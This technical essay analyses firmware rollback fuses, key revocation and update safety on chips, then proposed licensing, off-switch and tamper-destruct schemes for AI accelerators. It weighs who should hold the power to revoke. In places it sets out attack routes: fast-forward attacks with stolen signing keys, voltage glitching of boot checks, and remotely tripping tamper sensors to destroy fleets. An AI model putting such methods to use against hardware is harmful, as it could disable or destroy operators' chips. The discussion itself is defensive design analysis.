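A simpler safeguard is to lock the revocation fuses. Digi, which makes embedded boards based on NXP processors, burns the hashes of four keys into each secured device. The device uses one key at a time, and a boot loader command can revoke any except the last. Once the manufacturer has closed a device, so that it runs only signed firmware, the revocation fuses are write-protected by default. A manufacturer that wants to revoke keys must build its boot loader with a setting that leaves these fuses open.

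The lock stops a mistaken command, or malware in the operating system, from revoking a good key. But a manufacturer that never changed the default has spare keys and no immediate way to revoke a leaked one. The manufacturer may be able to send out a newly signed boot loader with the lock off, but so could whoever stole the key. Leaving the lock off from the start would save time in an emergency but would expose the fuses to attack for the life of the device.

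NVIDIA uses a stricter lock on its DRIVE chips for cars. It burns the rollback floor for its own firmware into fuses on the production line, and no software can write to those fuses. This rules out a remote fast-forward attack on that floor. It also needs fewer fuses, because a number that nobody has to raise later can be stored in ordinary binary. But when NVIDIA finds a vulnerability in its firmware, it can raise the floor only on chips it has yet to make, so cars already on the road keep the old one.

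Microchip takes the opposite approach on one of its chips and allows the threshold to be lowered again. According to Microchip's *Factory Secure Boot*, a new boot image can raise the threshold, but only a bitstream, the file that configures the chip's programmable circuits, can reset it. If an attempt to raise the threshold fails, the chip keeps either the old value or the new one, and it can still start after a power cut during the change.

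A mistaken or malicious increase on this chip is recoverable. But anyone who can load a suitable bitstream can also bring back old firmware, so rollback protection is only as strong as the controls on loading bitstreams.

### Letting only boot code burn the floor

If the minimum firmware version a chip accepts has to rise after deployment, designers can restrict which code raises it. Caliptra's approach could affect many servers because, according to CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have committed to using the design in their cloud chips and AMD in its server chips.

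Caliptra burns in a new minimum firmware version before the new firmware runs, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware cannot choose the minimum. A companion controller burns it in from its own boot ROM, and CHIPS Alliance allows only authenticated firmware to trigger this step.

An attacker who can sign images can still raise the floor, and so can an employee who enters the wrong number in a genuine release. The restriction also does not cover key revocations, because Caliptra's running firmware burns those.

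The design also depends on boot code that nobody can correct after manufacture. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in Caliptra's boot ROM that let an attacker with local access bypass Secure Boot during an update. The entry concerns unauthorised firmware and doesn't mention raising the floor, but the same boot code determines which images may raise it. Restricting burns to boot code reduces how much code a maker has to trust, but makes a mistake in that code much harder to fix.

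### What the maximum-version fuse is for

Caliptra also has a fuse field that sets a maximum version for the SoC manifest, a signed list of hashes for the other firmware on the chip. CHIPS Alliance gives the field 8 bits and lets makers program it after the chip has shipped, but gives no reason for the maximum in the field's definition.

The most likely reason is to keep version numbers within the range that the floor can record. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* says that the vendor chooses the highest version, up to a limit set by the size of the rollback fuse field. The manifest stores its version in 4 bytes, which can hold numbers above 4 billion, but its floor has 128 fuses and uses one-hot encoding, so it can count only to 128. A chip could not record a floor of 200 even if a properly signed manifest carried that number.

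A lower maximum might also limit a fast-forward attack. Suppose the floor is 7 and the chip refuses any manifest numbered above a maximum of 15. Someone with a stolen signing key could raise the floor only to 15, so the maker would lose 8 steps and still have 113 left.

This would work only if the attacker could not also raise the maximum. Since the field stays writable after shipping, the maker would need to protect it at least as well as the floor. The maker would also have to raise the maximum before issuing release 16, or the chip would reject a valid update.

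If the maximum is stored in ordinary binary, the maker also has to choose values that later burns can raise. A maximum of 15 (binary 01111) can become 31 (11111), but 20 (10100) can't become 24 (11000) because that would require changing a burned 1 back to 0.

### Checking an update before installing it

A device can avoid many failures by checking an update before overwriting anything. When a Caliptra chip receives an update through its running firmware, that firmware rejects the whole package if its version is below the minimum allowed. A similar check could have kept OnePlus phones from being bricked when their owners installed older software.

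For some components, the running firmware can also compare the version number inside the image with the one in the accompanying list. A mismatch suggests a mistake in one of them, so the chip rejects the package. This check cannot catch a wrong number that the maker entered in both places.

If a bad image gets past these checks, the boot ROM may still reject it. CHIPS Alliance describes an update that replaces the running firmware without a full power cycle. When the new image fails validation, the boot ROM restarts the existing firmware and reports the error.

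These checks weaken security very little, because the boot ROM runs its own test regardless of the running firmware's result. However, they only test whether the chip will accept an image, and an accepted image can still crash. An attacker who controls the running firmware can also skip them.

In one case, the designers put availability ahead of rollback protection. If a component has no assigned fuse field, the chip logs a warning and skips that component's individual floor check. This lets a maker add a new component without stopping the chip from starting, but an attacker may be able to bring back an old version of that component.

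### Waiting before the floor rises

A device can also run a new release for a while before raising the minimum version it will accept. Espressif's chip waits until the new application has passed its own tests. OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, the documentation for an open-source security chip, includes a separate request to set the minimum security version, so the increase does not have to happen on the day the release is installed.

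Suppose a maker waits 30 days after a new release before revoking the old version. If the new release starts crashing after a week, owners can return to the old one, but the wait doesn't help if the fault first appears on day 40. The wait also gives attackers 30 more days to reinstall the old version and use its security hole.

If the running firmware is used to confirm that a new release works, an attacker who controls it could report success too early, or never report it and so keep the old version available. Components that support Caliptra's separate current and minimum version numbers can avoid this problem, because the maker judges whether a release worked before raising the minimum version in a later one.

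The chip itself would have to enforce a waiting period, because a thief with the signing key can bypass the maker's procedures. This requires a clock that the attacker cannot change. The chip could count successful starts instead, but a server that restarts every three months would take about a year to start five times.

Makers will also want a way to skip the wait when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability. An attacker who has taken over the release process would want the same shortcut, so it needs stronger protection than an ordinary release, such as approval by several parties.

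### Releasing an update in stages

A maker can update a small part of the fleet before the rest. Suppose a faulty release would permanently disable any server that installs it, and the maker has 100,000 servers to update. It sends the release to 1 percent of them on the first day and plans to send it to the rest over the following week. If the fault shows immediately, the maker loses 1,000 servers and stops the release before it reaches the other 99,000.

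If the fault shows only when a server restarts, the result depends on when servers restart. In this table, each server normally restarts once every 90 days.

| When the fault shows | Failures on the first day | Likely total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At the next restart, with restarts spread evenly | About 11 | About 11, if the maker stops at once and repairs the others before they restart |
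| At the next restart, with no restarts until the release is complete | 0 | Up to 100,000 |
| At the next restart, after the maker restarts the first 1,000 on purpose | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third case is the most dangerous because the release passes every stage, and the whole fleet may fail during the same maintenance period. The maker can prevent this by deliberately restarting the first servers. It can also begin with 10 servers instead of 1,000, so a fault affecting every server destroys only 10. The main drawbacks are a slower release and some interrupted work.

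Testing a release that burns fuses should include switching the power off and on again, because a server could pass a warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting power, and still fail the next time its power goes off. On Caliptra, a warm reset skips firmware validation. CHIPS Alliance also specifies that during a cold boot, when the chip starts from scratch, it loads its rollback fuses into the registers used for checking.

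Small rollout stages can miss rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction p of servers at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure among n servers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A first stage of 1,000 servers has about a 63 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one server in 1,000, while a stage of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance. Sending the same release to a whole fleet of 100,000 servers would disable about 100 of them.

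Faults often affect only certain machines, such as those with a particular motherboard, and a stage drawn from a single data centre might include none of them. The first stage should therefore include every hardware type and firmware version in the fleet, even if that makes it larger.

Staging works much better against mistakes than against attackers. The maker's update system, not the chip, normally enforces the stages, so an attacker who controls that system can send a release to every server at once. A thief with a signing key and another way to reach the servers can bypass the system. Staging also leaves the last servers exposed for longer. With four weekly stages, they receive a security fix three weeks after the first servers do, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime.

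### Keeping a way to recover

Because some faults will get past all these precautions, NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience (SP 800-193) cover recovery as well as protection and detection. According to CHIPS Alliance's summary, a device needs a trusted component that can restore firmware when it detects corruption or when an administrator tells it to.

CHIPS Alliance leaves recovery out of Caliptra's core and assigns it to other parts of the chip or to a separate controller on the circuit board. It argues that someone with physical access could disable a recovery feature wherever the designers put it. That is reasonable for physical attackers, but makers still need recovery to work after a bad update or a remote attack.

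NVIDIA's *Ratchet Constraints* describes a chip that stops booting and automatically starts recovery when it rejects a software image whose version is below the minimum set in its fuses. The chip can still fail to start.

Recovery can repair damaged storage, an interrupted update or firmware that crashes, but only with an image the chip accepts. If a maker raises the minimum accepted version from 7 to 10, a recovery copy numbered 8 becomes useless. The maker should replace that copy and test that the device starts from the new one before raising the minimum. Thor enforces a similar order for keys, but makers may have to enforce it themselves for version numbers.

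A maker could also prepare for a fast-forward attack by signing an emergency image in advance with the highest number the fuses can hold. This could shorten an outage considerably. But on a chip that automatically raises its floor to match a new image, installing the emergency image would raise the floor to its maximum, so anyone who stole a copy could carry out the attack without the signing key. It may be safer to keep the code ready and tested, and to sign it only when needed.

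A recovery route also gives attackers another way to attack the chip. If signature validation works, they cannot use the route to run unsigned firmware, but they may be able to load an old release that the anti-rollback floor still permits. A flaw in the code that receives recovery images would be worse, because that code may be in the boot ROM, where no update can fix it.

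## Rollback limits and proposed off-switches in AI accelerators

NVIDIA and AMD, two of the main makers of AI accelerators, restrict some firmware downgrades. Neither company appears to document publicly whether fuses enforce these restrictions, so customers may not know which updates they can undo. This uncertainty matters more for accelerators than for phones because one operator may update 100,000 identical chips together. Some researchers also want to add new ways to disable accelerators so that stolen or smuggled ones stop working.

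### What NVIDIA and AMD publish about downgrades

NVIDIA's clearest rollback limit applies to its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support customers who use its Secure AI features in returning to Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once they have installed 1.8.0 or later. Secure AI protects a customer's data while the GPU is processing it, even from whoever runs the server. The statement of this limit does not mention systems with these features turned off.

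NVIDIA does not explain what happens if someone tries to install older firmware anyway. The GPU might reject it, the update tool might block the installation, or the firmware might run without NVIDIA's support. Even if the GPU rejects it, the minimum allowed version could be stored in protected rewritable memory rather than in fuses.

NVIDIA's H100 can probably enforce a minimum firmware version. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100, according to which a security device checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start and provides both rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers that the H100 has secure memory for storing the minimum version, but could not establish how much of that memory is free.

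This security device is a separate chip on the circuit board. It checks the firmware first, and a boot ROM inside the GPU then checks it again, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The floor could therefore be in either chip or both. If only the external chip held a floor that was too high, a workshop might be able to save the GPU by replacing that chip. If the floor was in the GPU's own fuses, the owner would need new firmware from NVIDIA.

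NVIDIA burns some fuses on Hopper GPUs after selling them. Its advisory on memory repairs describes diagnostics that run before a customer returns a faulty GPU. They can burn fuses that permanently switch off a bad memory channel, which lets the GPU stay in use. Several older drivers then fail to verify the GPU because its measurements no longer match the expected ones, so customers have to install a newer driver. These fuses are unrelated to firmware versions, but this case shows that a permanent change in the field can cause problems with software that worked before.

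Some refused downgrades have other causes. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200, a server with Blackwell GPUs, says that operators who install firmware bundle 26.07.1 cannot return the retimers, which keep signals clean between components, to an earlier bundle, even though the retimer firmware has the same version in both. NVIDIA calls this a "design limitation". An ordinary floor would not explain it, because a floor accepts an equal version number. The *Known Issues* for the older DGX H100 and H200 describes the same restriction starting with bundle 26.07.2. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* rule out downgrading the ConnectX-8 network card below version 40.45.1020 but give no reason.

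Other downgrades are routine. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, updated in July 2026, includes "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade" among its standard procedures.

NVIDIA discloses more about its car chips. It says that on one platform, the rollback floor for NVIDIA's own firmware is the sum of two fuse values. NVIDIA burns one in its factory, and the other belongs to the manufacturer that builds the product. NVIDIA calls the second a field fuse, which suggests that the manufacturer can raise the total after the chip leaves NVIDIA. Publishing a comparable rule for data-centre GPUs would resolve most of the questions about firmware 1.8.0.

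AMD's accelerators can block downgrades too. In release notes for the MI350X, AMD (2025) reported fixing a fault in which the server's management software recorded no event when it blocked a downgrade of the firmware bundle. The notes also list a security version and a signing key number for one component. A chip could use the first to set a rollback floor and the second to revoke keys, but AMD does not give the rule for rejecting a downgrade. Both numbers were 0 in that release and the previous one, so a rise in that security version cannot have blocked a downgrade between them. AMD's May 2026 notes for the MI300X give no rollback rule (AMD, 2026).

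AMD's firmware tool nevertheless offers rollback as an ordinary function. In its July 2026 guide to the tool, AMD (2026) gives commands for restoring MI50 through MI350 GPUs to their factory firmware. AMD also requires all GPUs in a system to run the same firmware versions. If a replacement GPU's minimum allowed firmware version were newer than the version on the other GPUs, the operator would have to update the others.

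### The cost of losing a whole fleet

Frontier AI developers typically train on more than 100,000 advanced chips, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They expected the largest data centres then under construction to hold hundreds of thousands. If an update bricks N chips, the loss is roughly

L = N × (P + r × T)

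where P is the price of a replacement, r is the rental value of one chip for an hour, and T is the average number of hours until a replacement is running.

Prices and delivery times vary by chip and contract, so this example uses round numbers. It assumes that a replacement chip costs $30,000, a working chip earns $2 an hour, and the supplier can deliver 4,000 chips a week. Replacing a fleet of 100,000 would then take 25 weeks. With steady deliveries, the average wait for a chip would be about 12.5 weeks, or 2,100 hours.

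| What happens | Replacement hardware | Lost rental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips stop, and new firmware restores them after three days | None | $14 million | $14 million |
| 100,000 chips are bricked | $3 billion | $420 million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 million chips are bricked across many customers | $30 billion | $42 billion | $72 billion |

If replacements arrive at a fixed rate of m chips an hour, the average wait to replace N bricked chips is N/(2m) hours, so total lost rental grows with the square of N. Bricking ten times as many chips therefore costs a hundred times as much in lost rental, which makes a fault that affects every customer of one manufacturer much worse than the same fault at one company. The manufacturer might build chips faster in response, but it would also have to supply customers who were already waiting for orders.

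The formula overstates the hardware loss for an ageing fleet because the owner gets new chips in place of used ones. It leaves out interrupted training runs and any compensation the operator owes its customers.

Three days is a plausible repair time if the maker already has a working image. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* gives an update time of about 12 minutes for a whole tray of eight GPUs. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 trays, so 50 technicians who each updated one tray at a time would need about 50 hours. An operator that updates its servers in parallel could also install a faulty release on the entire fleet in an afternoon.

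Spare parts help very little, because operators size their stocks for random failures. Suppose 5 percent of chips fail each year and a new order takes 25 weeks. A fleet of 100,000 chips would then have about 2,400 failures on average before the order arrived, with a standard deviation of about 48, so a stock of 2,550 spares would almost always be enough.

If one fault bricks the whole fleet, the same stock covers about 2.5 percent of it. Larger operators could replace a smaller share of their chips because they hold fewer spares per chip. A fleet of 1,000 chips would need 39 spares, or 3.9 percent, for the same level of safety against random failures, because these average out less well in a small fleet. Averaging doesn't help an operator of any size when every chip fails for the same reason.

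Spares in a warehouse have not received the faulty update. But a technician who installs one in an AMD server has to match its firmware to that of the other GPUs, which could brick the spare too. The operator should therefore leave spares in storage until it knows the cause.

### A licence that depends on the rollback floor

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced AI chips, but they do not stop a smuggled chip from working. Petrie's 2024 paper describes a remedy called offline licensing, which Aarne and colleagues and Kulp and colleagues had already proposed in outline. A regulator issues each chip a licence for a fixed amount of work, after which the chip halts until it receives another. Petrie's version needs new firmware but no new hardware. After the usual start-up checks, it works like this:

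1. The firmware looks for a stored licence that names this particular chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
2. It verifies the regulator's signature with a public key that the maker has included in the firmware.
3. It records the licence's number in secure memory and adds the licensed amount to the chip's allowance.
4. It reduces the allowance as the chip's clock runs. At zero, the chip stops and the firmware looks for another licence.

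Petrie's example licence covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 2 gigahertz would use it up in just under six days.

The scheme depends on the rollback floor to constrain the owner, whereas on a phone the floor is meant to protect the owner from a thief. Older firmware carries the maker's valid signature but has no licence check, so without a raised floor an owner could reinstall it to escape the scheme. Petrie therefore asks owners to raise the floor when they install the licensing firmware, and asks the maker to raise it in the factory on new chips. The regulator could then request a signed report from each chip to confirm the change.

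The maker would also have to keep every later release secure. If a flaw let owners skip the licence check, the maker would have to raise the floor again, using up another step.

The maker, unlike the owner, can undo the scheme by signing a release without a licence check and numbering it at or above the floor. Licensing of this kind therefore lasts only as long as the maker cooperates or the law compels it to.

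The record of used licences could cause more trouble than the rollback floor. Petrie suggests storing it in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, six-day licences would last 600 days. Petrie would compensate by making each licence cover more use. For 100 licences to last five years, each would have to cover about 18 days, and a stolen chip could run for that long before stopping.

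A full licence record is worse than a rollback floor at its maximum because the accelerator can't accept any new licence. Each new licence needs a higher number than the last one, while new firmware only has to match the floor.

This also makes a fast-forward attack possible. Petrie treats theft of the regulator's key as a way to run chips without permission, but a thief could also use the key to sign a licence with the highest possible number. Any chip that used that licence would then refuse all later ones. The firmware could prevent this by accepting only the next number in the sequence. Even without that precaution, the chip would not be bricked as long as the maker could still sign firmware that kept the record differently.

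Petrie also describes a version that needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. A licence therefore cannot be reused, but the chip will not work after a restart until the regulator replies.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

Firmware licensing can fail at a single point, the signature check at start-up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common physical attack on this check. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the check runs, which can make it pass when it should fail.

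*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout the chip. Each block has its own allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip powers on. To increase it, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out of the chip. An authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries, signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature, adds to its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it permits.

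Each block controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to its address. When the block's count reaches zero, that function stops. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of the H100.

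Making an attacker defeat a great many blocks also gives the chip more ways to fail, because the owner needs nearly all of them to work. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming during the chip's life, and one jammed block was enough to spoil the chip's results, about 1 percent of chips would fail. That rate might be tolerable, but a design error in every block could stop the whole fleet, and a firmware update could not correct the circuits. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects chip designers' existing methods for other circuits to control the risk.

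Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the others, but the owner then depends on all of them.

One variant counts licences in antifuses instead of using random numbers. Antifuses start disconnected, and a high voltage can permanently connect them. Petrie calculates that 2,000 of them would be enough for daily licences over five years. However, losing power resets a block's allowance to zero, so each restart needs a new licence. A server that restarted four times a day would use up the antifuses in about 500 days, after which those blocks could accept no more licences.

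Adding such circuits to the world's accelerators would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimated that hardware changes would need one to four years to reach all the leading designs, and that the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

### Stopping a chip by an act or by an omission

Revocation disables a chip only if someone does something. A licence disables it if nobody does anything. The two therefore fail in different ways:

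| Situation | Revoked keys or a raised floor | A lapsing licence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is hidden or offline | It keeps running, because no update arrives | It stops when its allowance runs out |
| A legitimate data centre loses its network | It keeps running | It stops when its allowance runs out |
| The authority loses its private keys | It keeps running but can get no new firmware | It stops when its allowance runs out |
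| A thief steals the keys | The thief may be able to disable the chips | The thief can run chips without permission |
| Someone stops the chip by mistake | It needs new firmware that it will accept, if any can exist | It needs a new licence |

Petrie chose a licence that needs constant renewal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. A licence clearly works better than revocation for disabling such a chip. But a chip in a legitimate data centre whose network has failed also receives no licence, so it switches off just as it would in a smuggler's warehouse.

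A lapse is usually recoverable, since the next licence restores the chip. Under the assumptions above, a lapse across a fleet of 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day in lost rental. At that rate, the losses would take almost two years to equal the cost of bricking the same fleet.

A lapsed licence also need not stop a chip completely. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences whose expiry only reduces a chip's capacity or limits one function, such as memory transfers. A legitimate operator could then continue lighter work during an outage, but so could a smuggler. O'Gara and colleagues also point to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Leaving an optional function locked is much less dangerous than stopping a chip already in use.

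### Lost keys, stolen keys and broken networks

Petrie lists three threats to the system that issues the licences. An attacker could destroy all the authorisation keys, which would permanently disable the chips, or steal the keys and issue unlimited licences. Someone could also cut the connection between the chips and the authoriser.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, hardware security modules and strict physical access controls to guard against destruction of the keys. These precautions are sensible, but the consequences of losing the keys depend on where the chip stores the matching public key.

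In the 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key. If the regulator lost its private key, the maker could restore the fleet by signing a new release that contains a different public key. In the 2025 design, manufacturers build the public key into the circuits, partly so that nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture, but this also means nobody can replace it. If the authoriser lost every private key, the chips might still start, but they could not compute, and new firmware would not fix them. The owner would have to replace the hardware, as with a bricked chip.

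Designers could build in several public keys and keep some of the matching private keys in reserve. This would protect the fleet if the authoriser lost a key, but not if someone stole one, because the blocks would still accept the stolen key. To shut out the thief, the blocks would need a way to revoke keys, which would create the risk of revoking the wrong ones.

Petrie's main defence against theft is a quorum, so that no single party can issue licences. The 2024 paper gives the example of requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators. A quorum makes theft harder but can make it easier to lose the ability to issue licences. If k of n holders must sign, a thief has to compromise k of them, but licensing stops once n − k + 1 holders lose their keys or refuse to sign. With five holders and a quorum of three, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but losing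 any one stops the fleet.

The number of licences is a bigger obstacle to careful signing. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People cannot review requests at that rate, so each key holder would need an automated signing system that stayed online. An intruder in those systems could obtain licences without copying a key. The holders could instead periodically approve a list of permitted chips and let machines sign licences only for those, but the list would then be as valuable to an attacker as the keys.

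Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. This limits the damage from one theft and, if the authoriser stores the keys separately, from one lost key.

For network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or delivered storage devices as a backup. This works well while the power stays on. If each chip can hold a week's allowance and tops it up twice a day, every chip has at least six and a half days left when the network fails. A longer allowance would give operators more time for repairs, but would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

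A power cut removes this protection, because every allowance in the 2025 design resets to zero. Operators cannot store licences in advance, since each licence must match a random number that the block has not yet generated. If a storm cut both the power and the network, the chips would stay idle after the power returned. A courier would have to carry the new numbers to the authoriser and bring the licences back. The chips would need uninterrupted power throughout, because another restart would produce different numbers.

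Even with a working network, a mass restart could overload the authoriser. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each containing 1,000 blocks, would need 100 million licences at once. An authoriser that could sign 23,000 licences a second would take more than an hour to issue them, even if it served nobody else. An attacker could prolong the outage by flooding the authoriser with false requests, much as attackers flooded Viasat's servers in 2022.

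The 2024 design copes better with power cuts because a chip can store several unused licences and loses only the unused part of the current one when the power goes off. But owners could stockpile licences and keep using their chips after a regulator had decided to stop them. To discourage this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. A regulator therefore has to choose between a system that keeps working through failures and one that it can shut off quickly.

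### Chips that disable themselves after tampering

Licences and revocation records are useless if an attacker can cut the circuits that enforce them. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider putting accelerators inside enclosures that respond to physical attack. Their wider design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, adds a small processor that checks and can restrict how an accelerator is used. A seal that shows tampering is enough if inspectors only want to know whether someone has interfered. But if the design has to prevent future misuse even when the accelerator's owner openly attacks it, Petrie and Aarne want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently.

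They describe three ways of doing this:

- Capacitors charge during normal use and then release enough voltage to destroy important parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the chip connect permanently and leave it inoperable. Designers would have to include them from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that reacts at very high temperature, burns the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

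The first and third cause physical damage that firmware cannot repair. The second uses one-time-programmable bits, much like the fuses that hold a rollback floor, but the chip has no version number that a new image could match. In all three cases, the owner has to replace the hardware. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone disconnects the power.

The sensors could measure a fine electrical mesh around the accelerator, or detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, any of which can trigger the response, so that there is no single point for an attacker to disable. This makes an attack harder but creates more ways to destroy a chip by mistake. Their design requirements include that false alarms be rare.

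Isolated false alarms would be affordable. If they destroyed one chip in 10,000 each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose ten. Each false alarm would cost more if one enclosure protected many chips. At $30,000 a chip, destroying a rack of 72 accelerators would cost more than $2 million in hardware.

False alarms with a common cause are more dangerous. A single accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a cooling failure could quickly raise the temperature of every chip in a hall. If this triggered the sensors' response to an attack, an ordinary breakdown would destroy every chip. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to be triggered would reduce the risk, but an attacker could then prevent the response by disabling one kind.

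An attacker could also try to destroy a fleet by deliberately creating conditions that set off the tamper sensors. This would not require a signing key or a flaw in the code that burns fuses. An attacker who had taken over the servers' management controllers might be able to do it remotely by changing fan speeds or voltages.

Some responses are milder than permanent disablement. In the 2024 design, a chip discards the rest of its current licence when its usage meters disagree. The 2025 design resets the affected block's allowance when it detects a voltage disturbance. Both stop the chip until a new licence arrives, so a false alarm causes hours or days of downtime but doesn't destroy the hardware. However, an attacker with a stolen chip can try again each time they receive a licence, whereas permanent disablement gives them only one attempt per chip. Petrie and Aarne also discuss an enclosure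 whose physical properties generate a secret key, which the accelerator needs to decrypt its firmware. Damaging the enclosure destroys the key. They warn that a single leaked copy of that firmware could let an attacker restore every chip protected in this way.

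## Who should hold the power to revoke on AI chips

Safeguards can limit which fuses a chip will burn, but someone still has to decide when to burn them. For NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, that is probably NVIDIA, because these chips run only firmware that it has signed. Some governments and researchers want a share in such decisions, or a separate power to switch chips off, and owners want the chance to refuse. The argument against leaving the decision to any one party has three premises:

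1. Someone must be able to revoke signing keys, because otherwise a chip trusts a leaked key for as long as it works.
2. Whoever can revoke keys irreversibly can disable the whole fleet.
3. Any single holder of this power could make a mistake, lose control of it to hackers or give in to coercion.

If all three are true, designers should divide the power, limit it or make its effects reversible.

### Objections to the premises

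Someone who doubts the first premise could instead have customers check signed reports, like those an H100 produces, and refuse to use chips that run unapproved firmware. This requires no fuses to be burned, and customers could correct a mistake by editing their list of approved firmware. It works only if the malicious firmware cannot falsify the report, and it does not help if an attacker has already broken into the owner's servers. An owner who keeps a few thousand chips in one guarded building might accept that risk, but a maker that sells the same chip to many customers cannot assume they are all so careful.

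The second premise is false for some chips. On NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, nobody can revoke the last key, so the manufacturer can sign replacement firmware as long as it still has that key's private half. More accurately, whoever can revoke keys can disable the fleet until someone supplies new firmware, and can disable it permanently if they can also revoke the last key or block the new firmware.

The power to revoke lets a hostile maker do more damage than it could by only signing firmware that crashes every chip. An owner can recover from a crash by reinstalling the previous image, unless the maker has also revoked the key that signed it. The short outage from a recoverable crash costs far less than replacing the fleet.

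The third premise is hard to deny, but one careful key holder might still be safer than five careless ones. A company that alone controls revocation knows it will be blamed for a disaster, whereas five signers may each assume that another has checked the release. Care helps much less against coercion, because a company that stores its keys well still has to obey the governments of the countries where it operates.

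Dividing the power also slows revocation, and attackers can use a leaked key while the holders confer. The delay matters most when attacks have already begun. In other cases, collecting signatures is unlikely to be the slowest step. Microsoft could revoke its 2011 boot manager certificate without anyone else's signature, but the change has still taken years because so many PCs had to be ready first.

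### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA made the best-known argument against outside control in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It responds to proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, and says that NVIDIA's chips have no such controls and should not have them. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so a stolen kill switch could do harm far beyond AI.

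The company calls kill switches single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using copies of the keys held in escrow by a third party. Researchers found flaws that would have let people tamper with the system, and the government's access made users trust the system less.

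Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposing chips that need regular authorisation from the compute provider and stop working without it. They compare this to remotely deactivating a lost or stolen iPhone. NVIDIA rejects such comparisons because a phone's owner chooses and controls the feature. The distinction is fair, because the phone's switch protects the owner from a thief, while a chip licence also lets someone else stop the owner from using the chip.

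NVIDIA's argument is strongest against a secret switch controlled by one party and weaker against designs such as Petrie's, which require several parties to sign each licence. A flaw in such a design could still affect every chip, but an attacker could not control the chips with a single stolen key.

Much of the objection also applies to NVIDIA itself. NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware, and at least one H100 model supports key revocation. Someone who stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or a government that gave the company orders, might be able to disable GPUs belonging to thousands of customers. The statement does not discuss this power.

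There are three possible replies on NVIDIA's behalf:

- Revocation exists to protect owners from unsafe firmware. This is true, and NVIDIA rightly says that companies have a duty to fix vulnerabilities, which they cannot fully do while chips accept the old firmware. But a good purpose doesn't limit what a thief could do with the same keys.
- The owner decides whether to install an update, so NVIDIA cannot act alone. This is a real difference from a licence that runs out. It protects owners only if they know that an update will burn fuses, and NVIDIA does not explain publicly whether its limits on GPU downgrades use them.
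- Revocation is a documented feature and not a secret backdoor. That answers the complaint about secrecy, but a publicly known power can still be a single point of failure.

NVIDIA's remedy for single points of failure is to layer several safeguards. For its signing keys, that would mean requiring independent approval before any release that permanently changes what a chip accepts.

### What the US and Chinese governments want

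The main US proposal for controls on the chips themselves is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to find smuggled chips, not to switch them off. Eight House members from both parties introduced the House version in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have required companies to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. This approach is appealing because the US agency that enforces export controls has too few resources to follow chips through a long chain of companies and countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

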